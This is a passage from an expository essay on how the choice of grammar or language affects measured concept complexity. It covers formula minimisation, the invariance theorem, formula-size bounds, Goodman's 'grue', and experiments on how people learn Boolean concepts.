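So far, formulas could have any shape, but many grammars are stricter. Goodman and colleagues use one that produces only formulas in disjunctive normal form, where a formula is a list of alternatives joined by "or" and each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and". They compare such a formula to a dictionary entry with several senses.

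In this form, the shortest formulas for the six types have 1, 4, 4, 6, 7 and 12 literals. Type VI needs 12 because no two of its members differ in just one property, so none can be merged and the shortest description is a list of all the members. Type V needs 7 because "not-a" can't be factored out in a normal form, so it appears twice.

A normal form can also make a concept and its complement (the set of non-members) differ in length. In free-form formulas they always have the same length, because swapping "and" with "or" and negating every literal turns one into the other. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes this for circuits. For example, "(a or b) and (c or d)" has four literals, but its disjunctive normal form, "(a and c) or (a and d) or (b and c) or (b and d)", has eight. Its complement, "(not-a and not-b) or (not-c and not-d)", is already in disjunctive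 normal form and has four. So in this grammar, a researcher can double a feature's measured complexity by describing when it is on instead of when it is off.

Another choice is whether a formula can name a part and reuse it. The ten-literal formula for type VI contains "b exclusive-or c" once and its negation once, each written out with four literals. If the grammar allows us to name the first of these d, we can write (a and d) or (not-a and not-d). The definition and the new formula take four literals each, for a total of eight, plus any length the grammar adds for introducing a name. The saving grows quickly with more properties. Programming languages allow named parts by default, while logical formulas usually don't, so the two can give different measures of parity's complexity even if they have the same basic operators.

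### Charging for the symbols

*General Boolean Formula Minimization with QBF Solvers* (Calò and Levy, 2023) counts every symbol except parentheses, instead of counting only literals. A formula with n literals has n − 1 two-input operators, so counting "not" is the only change that can affect how formulas rank by length. Under this measure, "red" has length one and "not red" has length two, even though both are type I and the choice of which value to call "red" is arbitrary.

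Measuring length in bits makes more difference. If a grammar gives each of its rules a probability, the probability of a formula is the product of the probabilities of the rules that produce it, and its length in bits is −log₂ of that product. Suppose an expression is a literal with probability ½, or "and" or "or" joining two expressions, with probability ¼ each, and there are six equally likely literals. Each literal then adds 1 + log₂ 6, or about 3.6 bits, and each operator adds 2 bits. If we include exclusive-or and "iff" and give all four operators probability ⅛, each operator adds 3 bits.

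This means that adding an operator can make other formulas longer. Type VI still becomes much shorter, from 53.8 bits to 16.8. But type III rises from 20.3 bits to 23.3 and type IV from 25.9 to 29.9, because their formulas need more bits to distinguish "and" and "or" from the new operators, which they don't use. Counting literals leaves out these extra bits, so it makes a large vocabulary look better than it is.

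| Grammar and unit | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of members, literals | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Disjunctive normal form, literals | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| "And", "or", "not", as Feldman published, literals | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| "And", "or", "not", corrected, literals | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| With exclusive-or and "iff", literals | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
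| With "if … then … else" and "at most one of" as well, literals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "And", "or", "not", bits | 3.6 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 53.8 |
| With exclusive-or and "iff", bits | 3.6 | 10.2 | 23.3 | 29.9 | 16.8 | 16.8 |

Writing the grammar also means choosing its probabilities. If "or" is rare and "and" is common, a concept with many alternatives takes more bits to describe than one with many conditions. Goodman and colleagues say that any particular setting would be ad hoc, so they average over all settings with equal weight. In their grammar with four properties, a rule with a single condition has a probability of 1/288, or 8.2 bits. (They print about half that probability, but the factors they list multiply to 1/288.) A rule with two alternatives of two conditions each takes 24.0 bits if it uses all four properties, but 22.6 bits if one property appears twice and another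 not at all, although both versions have four literals. Averaging shortens the description of a rule that reuses a property because the first use is evidence that the property is common.

### Why the search is hard

Once the grammar is fixed, the obvious method is to try every formula in order of length until one matches the concept. Calò and Levy count the candidates. With m two-input operators, there are

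C_m × (number of operators)^m × (number of literals to choose from)^(m+1)

formulas, where C_m is the Catalan number, which counts the ways to place the parentheses. For three properties, with "and" and "or" as operators and six literals to choose from, there are 51,840 formulas of length four. A computer can rule all of these out for type IV in a moment. To show that type VI needs 10 literals, it would have to rule out about 3.7 trillion formulas of length nine. Testing each candidate is cheap, because a wrong formula usually fails on one of the first inputs. Calò and Levy estimate that a test takes fewer than two inputs on average.

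Searching through concepts is faster than searching through formulas. Any formula longer than one literal joins two shorter ones, so the length of any concept beyond a single literal is the smallest sum of the lengths of two concepts that combine into it. With three properties, there are 256 concepts and 65,536 pairs to combine. Four properties give 65,536 concepts and 4.3 billion pairs, which is still manageable. Five give 4.3 billion concepts, and six give 1.8 × 10¹⁹, too many to store. The method also stops working if formulas can name and reuse parts, because a formula that combines two expressions with a shared part can then be shorter than the sum of their lengths.

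Calò and Levy tried to do better with general-purpose solvers. They generated 100 random formulas of each size from 1 to 20 symbols, with at most four or five properties, and looked for the shortest equivalents using "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Trying every formula sometimes hit the time limit of 20,000 seconds, even on formulas of 15 symbols. So did a version that tested each candidate with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for an input that makes a formula true. A third version was much faster. It used one solver for the whole search for a formula that agrees with the original on every input. Its basic form limits how deeply the operators nest, and limiting the number of symbols requires an extra constraint.

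No method is likely to be fast on every concept. Even checking a proposed answer is hard, because it means showing that the short formula agrees with the long one on all 2ⁿ inputs. Complexity theorists call problems of the form "is there an X such that for every Y …" Σ₂ᵖ problems, and the hardest of them Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Jaakkola (2026), in *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions*, shows that finding the shortest formula, measured by how many times it mentions a property, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the strict sense that theorists usually use. The question had been open since at least 1979, and an AI model, GPT-Sol-6.1, found the proof. Buchfuhrer and Umans had proved a slightly weaker version in 2008.

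The proof reduces a covering problem to formula minimisation. Given n conditions that together cover every input, the covering problem is to decide whether some k of them would be enough. The proof builds a formula that contains a list with one entry for each condition. An entry can be left out as long as the remaining conditions still cover every input, so finding the shortest formula also finds the smallest cover. Jaakkola came to the minimisation problem from work on explaining classifiers. An explanation that is right about a classifier on every input is a formula equivalent to it, so finding the shortest such explanation is the same problem.

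*Modal Fragments* (2026) reports that minimisation with the usual operators is just as hard in this sense if repeated parts count only once. All of these results concern a concept already written as a formula. If the input is instead a table with all 2ⁿ rows, "fast" means fast relative to the size of the table, which is enormous for large n.

"Hard" here assumes that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems have solutions we can check quickly but can't find quickly. If P did equal NP, minimisation would be fast too. Recent AI proofs have not settled this, as the blog Computational Complexity noted in *Open No More* (2026). They have overturned a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, which said that the time to solve a standard satisfiability problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026)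 describes an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. Checking whether two formulas ever disagree is a satisfiability problem, so that step could become faster in theory. Older claims that a search "must" take exponential time need rechecking if they relied on the hypothesis.

Finding the shortest description is harder with programs than with formulas. A formula always gives an answer, but some programs run forever, and no general test can identify all of them. A search through all short programs can therefore get stuck on one that might still print the right output. No other method can work in every case either. Suppose a program of a million bits could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any sequence. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all sequences in order and print the first one whose complexity is over two million bits. But then a program of little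 more than a million bits would have printed that sequence, so its complexity could not be over two million bits.

### How to tell when a search has failed

When an exact search is too slow, researchers use a heuristic, which gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. That is enough to show that a concept is simple. To show that one concept is more complex than another, we need an upper bound for the simpler concept and a lower bound for the more complex one. Feldman's list had upper bounds of 4 for type II and 6 for type III, but both have a true length of 4, so the apparent difference was entirely due to the search.

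You can detect some search errors without knowing the true shortest length. One test is to rename the properties and search again, which shouldn't change the length. Suppose a program always splits a concept on its first property and then finds the shortest formula for each half. It gives type III six literals if "red" or "square" comes first and four if "large" comes first, so six can't be the shortest length. But the test can miss errors. Type IV treats all three properties alike, so the program gives it six literals in every order, although the true length is five.

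Another test compares grammars. Every formula in disjunctive normal form is also a free-form formula, so a concept's shortest free-form formula can't be longer than its shortest formula in disjunctive normal form. Feldman's six literals for type IV pass this test, but his six for type III fail it, because type III can be written in disjunctive normal form with only four.

The most reliable test compares concepts with one another. If a concept consists of everything in either of two others, its length can't exceed the sum of their lengths, because we can join their formulas with "or". The same goes for "and". For example, Type IV joins "not-a and (not-b or not-c)", which has three literals, and "not-b and not-c", which has two, with "or". Its length is therefore at most five, so a reported length of six is wrong. If a table covers all the concepts on some set of properties, each length comes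 from an actual formula, and every pair passes this test, then every length in the table is minimal.

Nobody can build a complete table for the features of a language model, but the test still works on the features someone has described. For example, one feature might cover both colour words and number words. If its description is longer than the separate descriptions of the two groups joined by "or", the search has missed a shorter one. Missing a shorter description matters most when concepts have similar lengths. Feldman's two errors were one and two literals, and the true lengths of types II to V differ by at most two.

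## Working out how far another language could change the result

Even a perfect search gives a concept's length in only one language, so we need a limit on how much that length could change in another. The invariance theorem gives such a limit for universal programming languages, but the limit is far too loose for concepts of the size people usually study, and the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary logical formulas.

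### The invariance theorem

To describe a concept with a program, we can write its extension as a string, with a 1 for each member and a 0 for each non-member. If the objects have three properties and are listed in the order 000, 001, 010 and so on, "red" is 00001111. Let K_U(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in a universal language U, and define K_V(x) the same way for another universal language V.

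Because U is universal, we can use it to write an interpreter for V, which is a program that reads any V program and carries it out. Now take the shortest V program for x and put the interpreter in front of it. Together they form a U program that outputs x. Its length is K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter, c. The shortest U program for x can't be longer than this one, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

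The interpreter doesn't depend on x, so c is the same for every string. Swapping the two languages gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c′, where c′ is the length of an interpreter for U written in V.

The size of c depends partly on how U separates the interpreter from the V program that follows it. The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) uses a constant of twice the length of the interpreter's code, which leaves room to mark where the interpreter ends. The notes use the theorem to justify calling complexity "an intrinsic characteristic of finite objects", which is close to Feldman's view of concepts.

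The theorem gives a weaker guarantee when comparing two concepts, because both description lengths can change. Suppose y's description is 40 bits longer than x's in V. Moving to U could lengthen x's description by as much as c and shorten y's by as much as c′, so the theorem guarantees that y's is still longer only if c + c′ is less than 40.

### Putting any list of concepts in any order

These constants have no general upper limit. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives the example of a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program in an ordinary language. But we can design another language in which the one-bit program "0" outputs the string, and "1" followed by any ordinary program runs that program. This language is universal because it can run everything the ordinary one can. An interpreter for it, written in the ordinary language, has to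 contain the million tosses, so c is about a million bits. In the other direction, c′ is one bit.

The same trick puts any finite list of concepts in any order. Suppose we want k concepts to have lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k. We start from a universal language U and define a new one as follows:

- The program 0 outputs the first concept, 10 outputs the second, 110 outputs the third, and so on, up to k − 1 ones followed by a zero.
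- If a program starts with k ones, the language ignores them and runs the rest as a U program.

Each concept on the list now has exactly the length we wanted, because any other program for it starts with k ones and is longer than k bits. Everything that isn't on the list becomes k bits longer. With the six concept types from the last section, a researcher could make type VI one bit long and type I six bits long, and everything else would become only six bits longer.

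The theorem applies to this language as it does to any other, even though most people would call the language rigged. As Müller puts it, "all the universal computers are created equal". If we want to exclude rigged languages, we need a reason from outside the theorem.

### How long a real interpreter is

The constants may be small for languages that weren't designed to favor a particular result. John Tromp designed binary lambda calculus partly to find out whether they are. In the lambda calculus, everything is a function, and a program can only define functions, apply them, and refer to their inputs. Tromp's version writes these as bits: 00 starts a definition, 01 starts an application, and a row of ones followed by a zero refers to an input.

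The language is very compact. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a 232-bit universal machine, a 167-bit program that lists which numbers are prime, and an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with only eight one-character instructions. Tromp leaves the reverse, a binary lambda calculus interpreter written in Brainfuck, as an exercise, so we know only one of the two constants.

Some constants are smaller. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) also gives a 124-bit interpreter for combinatory logic, which is closely related to the lambda calculus but has no variables. For comparison, Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine takes 5,495 bits.

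In the last section, the six concept types took between 3.6 and 53.8 bits with "and", "or" and "not". A short description of a language-model feature might take 10 to 50 bits. A gap of 40 bits between two features is less than the 124 bits between two closely related languages, and much less than 829. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that such concepts have the same order in any two of these languages.

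Using a universal language also narrows the differences we are trying to measure. In binary lambda calculus, the four-bit program 0010 copies its input to its output, so any string has a program only four bits longer than itself. A concept with three properties is a string of eight bits, so its complexity is at most 12 bits. No program is shorter than four bits, so no two of the 256 concepts can differ by more than eight bits, including types I and VI, which were 50 bits apart as formulas. Two concepts can differ by more than 829 bits only if they have at least ten properties, which requires a table of at least 1,024 rows.

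These constants are worst cases. Someone translating a particular Brainfuck program into lambda calculus will often find a version much shorter than the original program with an interpreter attached. So a gap smaller than the limit may well survive the change of language, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The theorem is much more useful for large objects, because 829 bits is only about 0.01% of a one-megabyte file.

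### Why the theorem doesn't cover logical formulas

The proof needs a language in which we can write an interpreter. An ordinary logical formula has a fixed number of inputs and can't read another formula as data, so it can't serve as one. A universal language can interpret formulas, so its shortest description of a concept is at most a constant longer than the shortest formula. But the theorem doesn't limit how much description lengths can differ between two logical grammars, which is the comparison most studies of concepts need.

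The difference can grow without limit. In a language with exclusive-or, a formula for the parity of n bits takes n literals, because we can join all the inputs in a row with exclusive-or. With only "and", "or" and "not", it takes at least n² literals, as Khrapchenko proved in 1971.

Khrapchenko's method only needs us to count pairs of objects. Let A be a set of non-members, B a set of members, and C the set of pairs, one from A and one from B, that differ in exactly one property. As *The quantum adversary method and classical formula size lower bounds* states the result, the number of literals is at least

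|C|² / (|A| × |B|)

For parity, we can let A contain all the non-members and B all the members, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ of each. Changing any one property of a member turns it into a non-member, so every member belongs to n pairs and there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs. The formula then gives n². With three properties, there are four members, four non-members and 12 pairs, so the bound is 144/16 = 9, only one less than type VI's true length of 10.

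If a formula has a single literal, a member and a non-member that differ in exactly one property must differ in the property in that literal, so each object belongs to at most one pair. The ratio is therefore at most 1 for any choice of A and B. If we join two formulas with "or", every member of the new concept is a member of at least one of the old ones, so we can divide B, and the pairs with it, between the two. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio for the whole is at most the sum of the ratios for the two parts. The same is true for "and", except that we divide the non-members instead. Each literal therefore adds at most 1, so a formula with a ratio of n² must have at least n² literals. Fojtík (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Boolean Formula Size*, treats this as one example of a general method in which any measure that meets these conditions gives a lower bound on the number of literals.

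Fojtík also shows that n² literals are enough when n is a power of two. The construction splits the inputs into two halves and uses a parity formula for each. Parity is true when exactly one of these two formulas is true, so the full formula is "(first and not second) or (not first and second)". Each half's formula appears twice, making four formulas on n/2 inputs. If each has (n/2)² literals, the total is n². For other values of n, *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2023) gives an upper limit of 4n² by the same construction.

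So parity's description lengths in the two languages differ by n² − n literals, and no constant bounds this difference for every n. The ratio between the lengths is n, so it grows too.

### How much a change of operators can cost

Although no constant limits the difference, there is a weaker limit. Berkholz, Kuske and Schwarz (2024), in *Boolean basis, formula size, and number of modal operators*, describe a 1975 result by Pratt. If two sets of operators can each express every concept, switching from one to the other lengthens a formula at most polynomially, which means the new length is at most a constant times a fixed power of the old one.

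The method first rearranges the formula so that its operators are not nested too deeply, then replaces each operator. Rearranging matters because replacing an exclusive-or writes out both of its inputs twice. If we write the parity of eight inputs as one long chain, "a exclusive-or (b exclusive-or (c …", the last inputs get copied repeatedly, and the result has 382 literals. If we first arrange the inputs in pairs, then pairs of pairs, the result has 64. In general, the chain gives 3 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 literals, which is exponential in n, and the balanced arrangement gives n².

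This limit fails for some richer grammars. Modal logic adds an operator that means "in some accessible place". If the objects are web pages, a formula could describe a page as "links to some page about colours". Berkholz and colleagues prove that removing "if and only if" from modal formulas can make them exponentially longer. We can't flatten a modal formula first, because we can't rearrange it freely around the new operator.

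They also work out which operators affect conciseness. "And", "or", "if … then" and "majority of three" are each monotone in every input. This means that making a given input true can change the result in only one direction, whatever the other inputs are. "If and only if" is not monotone, since making one input true can change the result either way, depending on the other. Any complete set of operators is about as concise as "and", "or" and "not" if all its operators are monotone. If even one isn't, the set is about as concise as those three with "if and only if" added. So a modal grammar can have at most two levels of conciseness, however many operators someone adds. By this test, "if … then … else" belongs with "if and only if".

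The exponential increase in length disappears when "accessible" divides the objects into groups, as in "some page on the same website". Pfau (2026), in *Boolean Basis and Succinctness of Modal Logic and Computation Tree Logic*, finds that it remains for several other kinds of accessibility, including "this page or any page reachable from it by links". It also remains in computation tree logic, a language for describing how a program might behave over time. This matters for interpretability because descriptions of features often need words like "some", as in "some earlier sentence mentions a colour", and Pratt's result for plain logical formulas doesn't cover such descriptions.

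Restricting the shape of formulas can also make them much longer. In disjunctive normal form, parity of n variables takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ alternatives with n literals each. Even if formulas can switch between "and" and "or" a fixed number of times from the outside in, the size needed for parity grows exponentially in some power of n. *The Average Sensitivity of Bounded-Depth Formulas* (2015) gives the trade-off between the number of levels and the size. So a concept's length in a normal-form grammar may not be bounded by any polynomial in its length in an unrestricted one.

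### Naming parts makes the languages agree more closely

The n² comes from copying each half of the parity formula. If a language allows named parts, we write each half only once. Computer scientists call such a description a circuit. A formula is a circuit that can't use any result twice.

In a circuit, we can replace each exclusive-or with three operators, "(a and not b) or (not a and b)", without writing out a and b again. The circuit becomes at most three times as large, counting only operators that take two inputs. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Boolean circuit* states more generally that, for any two complete sets of operators, circuit sizes differ by at most a constant factor.

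For parity, the factor is exactly three. *Simplifier* (2025) gives circuits for n inputs with n − 1 operators if exclusive-or is available and 3(n − 1) if it isn't. Schnorr proved that 3(n − 1) is the minimum with "and", "or" and "not". Each step of the proof fixes one input, chosen so that at least three operators become unnecessary. The remaining circuit computes the parity of the other inputs or its negation, so the step can be repeated n − 1 times. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) turns this proof into a procedure that finds input values for which any given smaller circuit gets parity wrong.

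| Inputs to parity | Formula with exclusive-or, literals | Formula with "and", "or", "not", literals | Disjunctive normal form, literals | Circuit with exclusive-or, operators | Circuit with "and", "or", "not", operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 7 | 21 |
| 64 | 64 | 4,096 | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 63 | 189 |

We can let a description define new operators as well as name results. A language without exclusive-or can then define it once, in about 20 bits, and reuse it. Adding or removing an operator now changes any length by at most about the length of its definition. The invariance theorem gives the same additive guarantee, because we also write an interpreter once and put it at the front, but a constant of 20 bits is far more useful than one of 829.

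In *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) compared formula lengths in 358 logical languages with how hard the same concepts are for neural networks to learn. They considered only concepts with up to four properties. In discussing whether this is a limitation, they argue that, by the invariance theorem, a concept's lengths in these languages differ only by an additive constant, which matters little once concepts are complex enough.

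That would be right if their languages could define new operators, but they can't. Expressing parity with only "and", "or" and "not" takes 12 more literals than it does with exclusive-or added when there are four properties, 56 more when there are eight, and 4,032 more when there are 64. The choice of operators can therefore matter more for larger concepts, not less. Their results for four properties don't depend on the remark, because they found the shortest formulas directly.

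The choice of operators hardly matters for most large concepts, but only because nearly all of them are about equally complex. Shannon proved that almost every concept with n properties needs a circuit of at least 2ⁿ/n operators, even if all two-input operators are available, and for large n no concept needs many more than that. With 20 properties, this is about 52,000 operators. Two concepts chosen at random will therefore have nearly the same description length. But changing the operators can make a big difference to the rare concepts with short descriptions, which are the ones people care about.

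### "Grue" and the choice of properties

So far the properties have stayed the same and only the operators have changed. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the choice of properties raises a harder problem. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims can't both be true of an emerald first examined after that date.

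Whether "green" has a shorter description than "grue" depends on which properties the language treats as basic. If they are "green", "blue" and "early" (examined before the date), then "green" takes one literal and "grue" takes four: (early and green) or (not early and blue). If they are "grue", "bleen" (blue if early and green otherwise) and "early", then "grue" takes one literal and "green" takes four: (early and grue) or (not early and bleen). The two languages are symmetric, so we can't use length to choose between them.

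The translation between these languages is only a few literals long, so the additive constant is tiny, but it still determines which hypothesis we prefer. More evidence usually outweighs a small difference in the length of the hypotheses. Here it can't, because both hypotheses give every observation before the date the same probability. Until then, we prefer whichever hypothesis is shorter in the chosen language, however many emeralds we examine.

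Philosophers have offered several reasons to prefer "green" to "grue". Rudolf Carnap argued that "green" is purely qualitative while "grue" refers to a time. Goodman replied that this holds only if we start from "green", since someone who starts from "grue" needs a time to define "green". He instead favoured words that people have often used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. W. V. Quine, in *Natural Kinds* (1969), appealed to an inborn sense of which things are similar, shaped by natural selection. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), held that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of anyone's language or history.

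These replies support different claims about complexity. Description length is relative to a community if we appeal to entrenchment, and to a kind of learner if we appeal to inborn similarity. Piantadosi and colleagues could accept either view. Only Lewis's reply would make complexity a fact about the concept itself, as Feldman wanted. But it provides no way to identify the natural properties, so we can't use it to choose between two grammars.

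A more practical reply is that a green detector needs only a light sensor, while a grue detector also needs a clock. That seems right for networks that get pixels as input, and it's a good reason to prefer "green" when describing them. But it depends on how the inputs reach the learner. If a camera swapped green and blue after the date, the green detector would need the clock instead.

### Looking for a natural universal language

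Müller tried to determine which universal languages are natural using mathematics alone, by asking which machines are easy for other machines to imitate. In the example with a million coin tosses, the rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are always hard to imitate.

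To try to measure how natural a universal machine is, Müller feeds it random bits. After each bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so the process is a random walk from machine to machine. Every step leads to a universal machine. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, that share could measure how natural the machine is. We could then average a string's probability over all the machines, weighted by naturalness, and get a complexity that doesn't depend on any one of them.

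The walk doesn't settle into stable shares. Müller constructs an endless sequence of universal machines in which the probability of moving from each machine to the next quickly approaches 1. A walk that starts at the first machine has a probability of at least 0.29 of following the sequence forever. Some smaller collections of machines do have stable shares, but someone has to choose the collection.

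Müller gives a more general reason why such attempts fail. If a collection of machines works, then renaming all its outputs by a computable rule that swaps strings with one another produces a collection that works equally well, and nothing in the mathematics favours the original. "Grue" is a renaming of this kind, because it swaps green and blue for everything that nobody examines before the date. Even writing a concept as a string involves an arbitrary choice, the order in which the objects are listed. "Red" is 00001111 and "large" is 01010101, although both are type I, and a different order would exchange the two strings.

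I find this argument convincing against a language that is natural for every purpose.

We can still prefer one language to another based on facts about a particular learner, because those facts change when we rename things.

Hector Zenil, Jean-Paul Delahaye and Fernando Soler-Toscano ran enormous numbers of small machines, rather than choosing one, and counted how often each string came out. A string with a short program tends to be a common output, so the researchers estimated a string's complexity as −log₂ of its frequency. In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2014), they and a colleague studied Turing machines with two symbols and five states, of which there are about 26.6 trillion. This gives estimates for strings of around a dozen bits, for which ordinary compression programs are useless. Zenil and Delahaye had earlier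 compared Turing machines with other simple kinds of computer, such as cellular automata, and found that the resulting rankings of strings by complexity were correlated.

This is evidence that simple, unrigged machines tend to agree about short strings, which the invariance theorem can't show. But the machines have a lot in common, because people designed all of them to work by small local steps on rows of symbols. Counting states is also a way of measuring a machine's description length, so starting with the "small" machines already assumes a language. If every machine's outputs were renamed in the same way, the machines would agree with each other just as well, but on a different ordering of the strings.

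Another argument for simplicity comes from Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Its predictions converge on the truth for any pattern that a computer can generate. Some people have concluded from this that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

Tom Sterkenburg shows in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that choosing a universal language for Solomonoff's method amounts to choosing how much probability each computable hypothesis gets before we see any data. The predictions converge because every such hypothesis gets some probability, not because the short ones get more. They would also converge with a language that made our favourite hypotheses very long, although the method might make more mistakes first. So the method's success supports the assumption that the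 pattern is computable, but gives no reason to trust any one language's measure of simplicity.

### Which comparisons survive

Someone can always design a language that gives either of two concepts the shorter description, so no comparison between them holds in every language. Whether a comparison holds across particular languages depends on what those languages allow.

| Languages | How much a length can change | When "y is longer than x" is sure to survive |
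|---|---|---|
| Universal programming languages | by the length of an interpreter | the gap is larger than the two interpreters together |
| Logical grammars that can define operators and properties | by about the length of the missing definitions | the gap is larger than the missing definitions in both directions together |
| Logical grammars that can name parts but not define operators | by a constant factor | the ratio is larger than the factors for the two directions multiplied together |
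| Plain logical formulas | up to a power of the length | check each language directly |
| Formulas with "some", or with limited nesting | exponentially | check each language directly |

For example, adding exclusive-or and "if and only if" to a circuit language can shrink a circuit to as little as a third of its size but can't enlarge it. So if one concept needs more than three times as many operators as another, it will still need more after the change. A ratio of exactly three isn't enough to guarantee this. With 64 inputs and no exclusive-or, parity needs 189 operators and "at least one is true" needs 63, but with exclusive-or both need 63.

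A researcher should list the grammars that a reasonable critic might propose, including ones with different properties, and work out how much translating between them can add to the length of a description. If the description lengths of two concepts differ by more than that, there is no need to search again. If they differ by less, the researcher has to find the shortest description of both concepts in each grammar, and can call one more complex only if the order is the same in every grammar. For example, with "red", "square" and "large" as the properties, type I is the simplest of the six types in every grammar from the last section that shortens the list of members, but types IV and VI reverse their order when we add exclusive-or.

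## Testing a grammar against how people learn concepts

When grammars rank concepts differently by complexity, we can choose between them by studying a particular learner. If people prefer the shortest description that fits what they have seen, they should have more trouble with concepts that take longer to describe in their mental language. We can then infer their primitives from what they find hard. For example, people who find exclusive-or harder than "or" probably don't have exclusive-or as a primitive. Any such experiment tests the grammar and the preference for short descriptions together, so a poor fit could be due to either.

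### Feldman's amoebas

Feldman tested every type of concept with three or four properties and two to four members. These 41 types fall into six families, each with a fixed number of properties and members. One family is the six types from Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. The largest, with four properties and four members, has 19 types.

For each concept, participants saw all the possible amoebas on one screen, with the members in the upper half and the non-members below. They studied the screen for five seconds per member, so 20 seconds for a concept with four members. The amoebas then appeared one at a time in random order, and participants pressed a button to say whether each was a member. Feldman recorded the proportion they got right. If a concept had unequal numbers of members and non-members, he tested two versions, one with the smaller group labelled as members and one with the larger.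 Across the six families of concepts, there were 215 participants.

People got fewer answers right as the formulas got longer, and they did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples". Together, length and labelling explained half the variance across the 76 versions (R² = 0.50). Within single families, length alone explained between 37% and 98%. However, two of the families have only three types each, and a straight line can easily fit three points.

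The labelling effect gives a new explanation for the old finding that people learn "red and square" more easily than "red or square". Both concepts have two literals, so length can't explain the difference. Feldman points out that each concept separates one kind of object from the other three. That kind is the only member of "red and square" but the only non-member of "red or square".

### The corrected lengths

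Vigo found that correcting Feldman's overlong formulas made little difference to the overall trend. In the versions that labelled the smaller group as examples, the published lengths explained 45% of the variance and the corrected lengths explained 42%.

The correction matters more for the six types. In the usual experiment, people find type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V about equally hard, and type VI hardest. Feldman's published lengths match this order exactly, and he presented the match as a simple explanation of a result that had puzzled psychologists for decades. With the corrected lengths, types II and III have four literals each, so they should be equally easy, and types III, IV and V no longer have equal lengths.

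The wrong lengths fit better than the right ones, possibly because Feldman's formula for type III has the form of a rule for three members with an exception for the fourth. The researchers who revised his catalogue in 2007 also ran experiments, and their participants used non-minimal rules of this kind. People who try a simple rule first and then add exceptions will often miss the shortest formula. If this explanation is right, difficulty depends on the description people find, and a theory of difficulty would need a search procedure as well as a grammar.

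### Fitting a learner to rival grammars

Feldman considered only one set of operators, but Piantadosi and colleagues compared many, using 108 concepts and 1,596 participants recruited online. Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. They saw 25 sets, one at a time, each with one to five objects that varied in shape, colour and size. For each set, they said which objects were wudsy and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. Whether an object was wudsy could depend on the others in its set, which allowed concepts such as "the only circle".

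Their model of the learner extends the one by Goodman and colleagues. It works in three steps:

- The grammar gives every formula a starting probability, as in the earlier calculation of lengths in bits, so short formulas made of common symbols start ahead.
- Each labelled shape raises the probability of formulas that give the right label and lowers that of the others. Recent shapes count for more, with a shape ten places back having about a tenth of the weight.
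- The predicted share of people who call a new shape wudsy is the total probability of the formulas that include it, adjusted for some random answering.

For each concept, participants saw one of two sequences of sets. Piantadosi and colleagues fitted the model, including the probability of each symbol, to the answers for one sequence, then used it to predict the answers for the other. The table shows the results for concepts that need only logical operators. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the answers it was not fitted to, so numbers closer to zero mean better predictions. The last two columns give the variance explained in the individual answers and in the average difficulty of each concept.

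| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | Answers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "iff" | −16,297 | 88% | 60% |
| "And", "or", "not", "iff" | −16,305 | 88% | 64% |
| Conjunctive normal form ("and" joining lists of alternatives) | −16,332 | 89% | 69% |
| Disjunctive normal form | −16,344 | 89% | 66% |
| "And", "or", "not" | −16,427 | 87% | 70% |
| "Not both" (NAND) only | −16,816 | 84% | 61% |
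| First grammar, with no preference for short formulas | −19,122 | 77% | 6% |
| Similarity to remembered examples | −23,634 | 55% | 15% |

The data rule out NAND as people's only operator, as two of the concepts show. With NAND alone, "not both circle and blue" takes one operator and two literals, while "circle and blue" takes three operators and four literals. But participants were more accurate on "circle and blue". Guessing can't explain this, because each concept's members are the other's non-members, so a guesser should do about equally well on both.

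The data don't show which of the top four grammars is best. Their order changed when Piantadosi and colleagues repeated the fitting, although all four still ranked above the rest. A statistical test on individual data points found no difference between the full grammar and the other three, or even between the full grammar and one with only "and", "or" and "not".

### How much of the fit comes from the grammar

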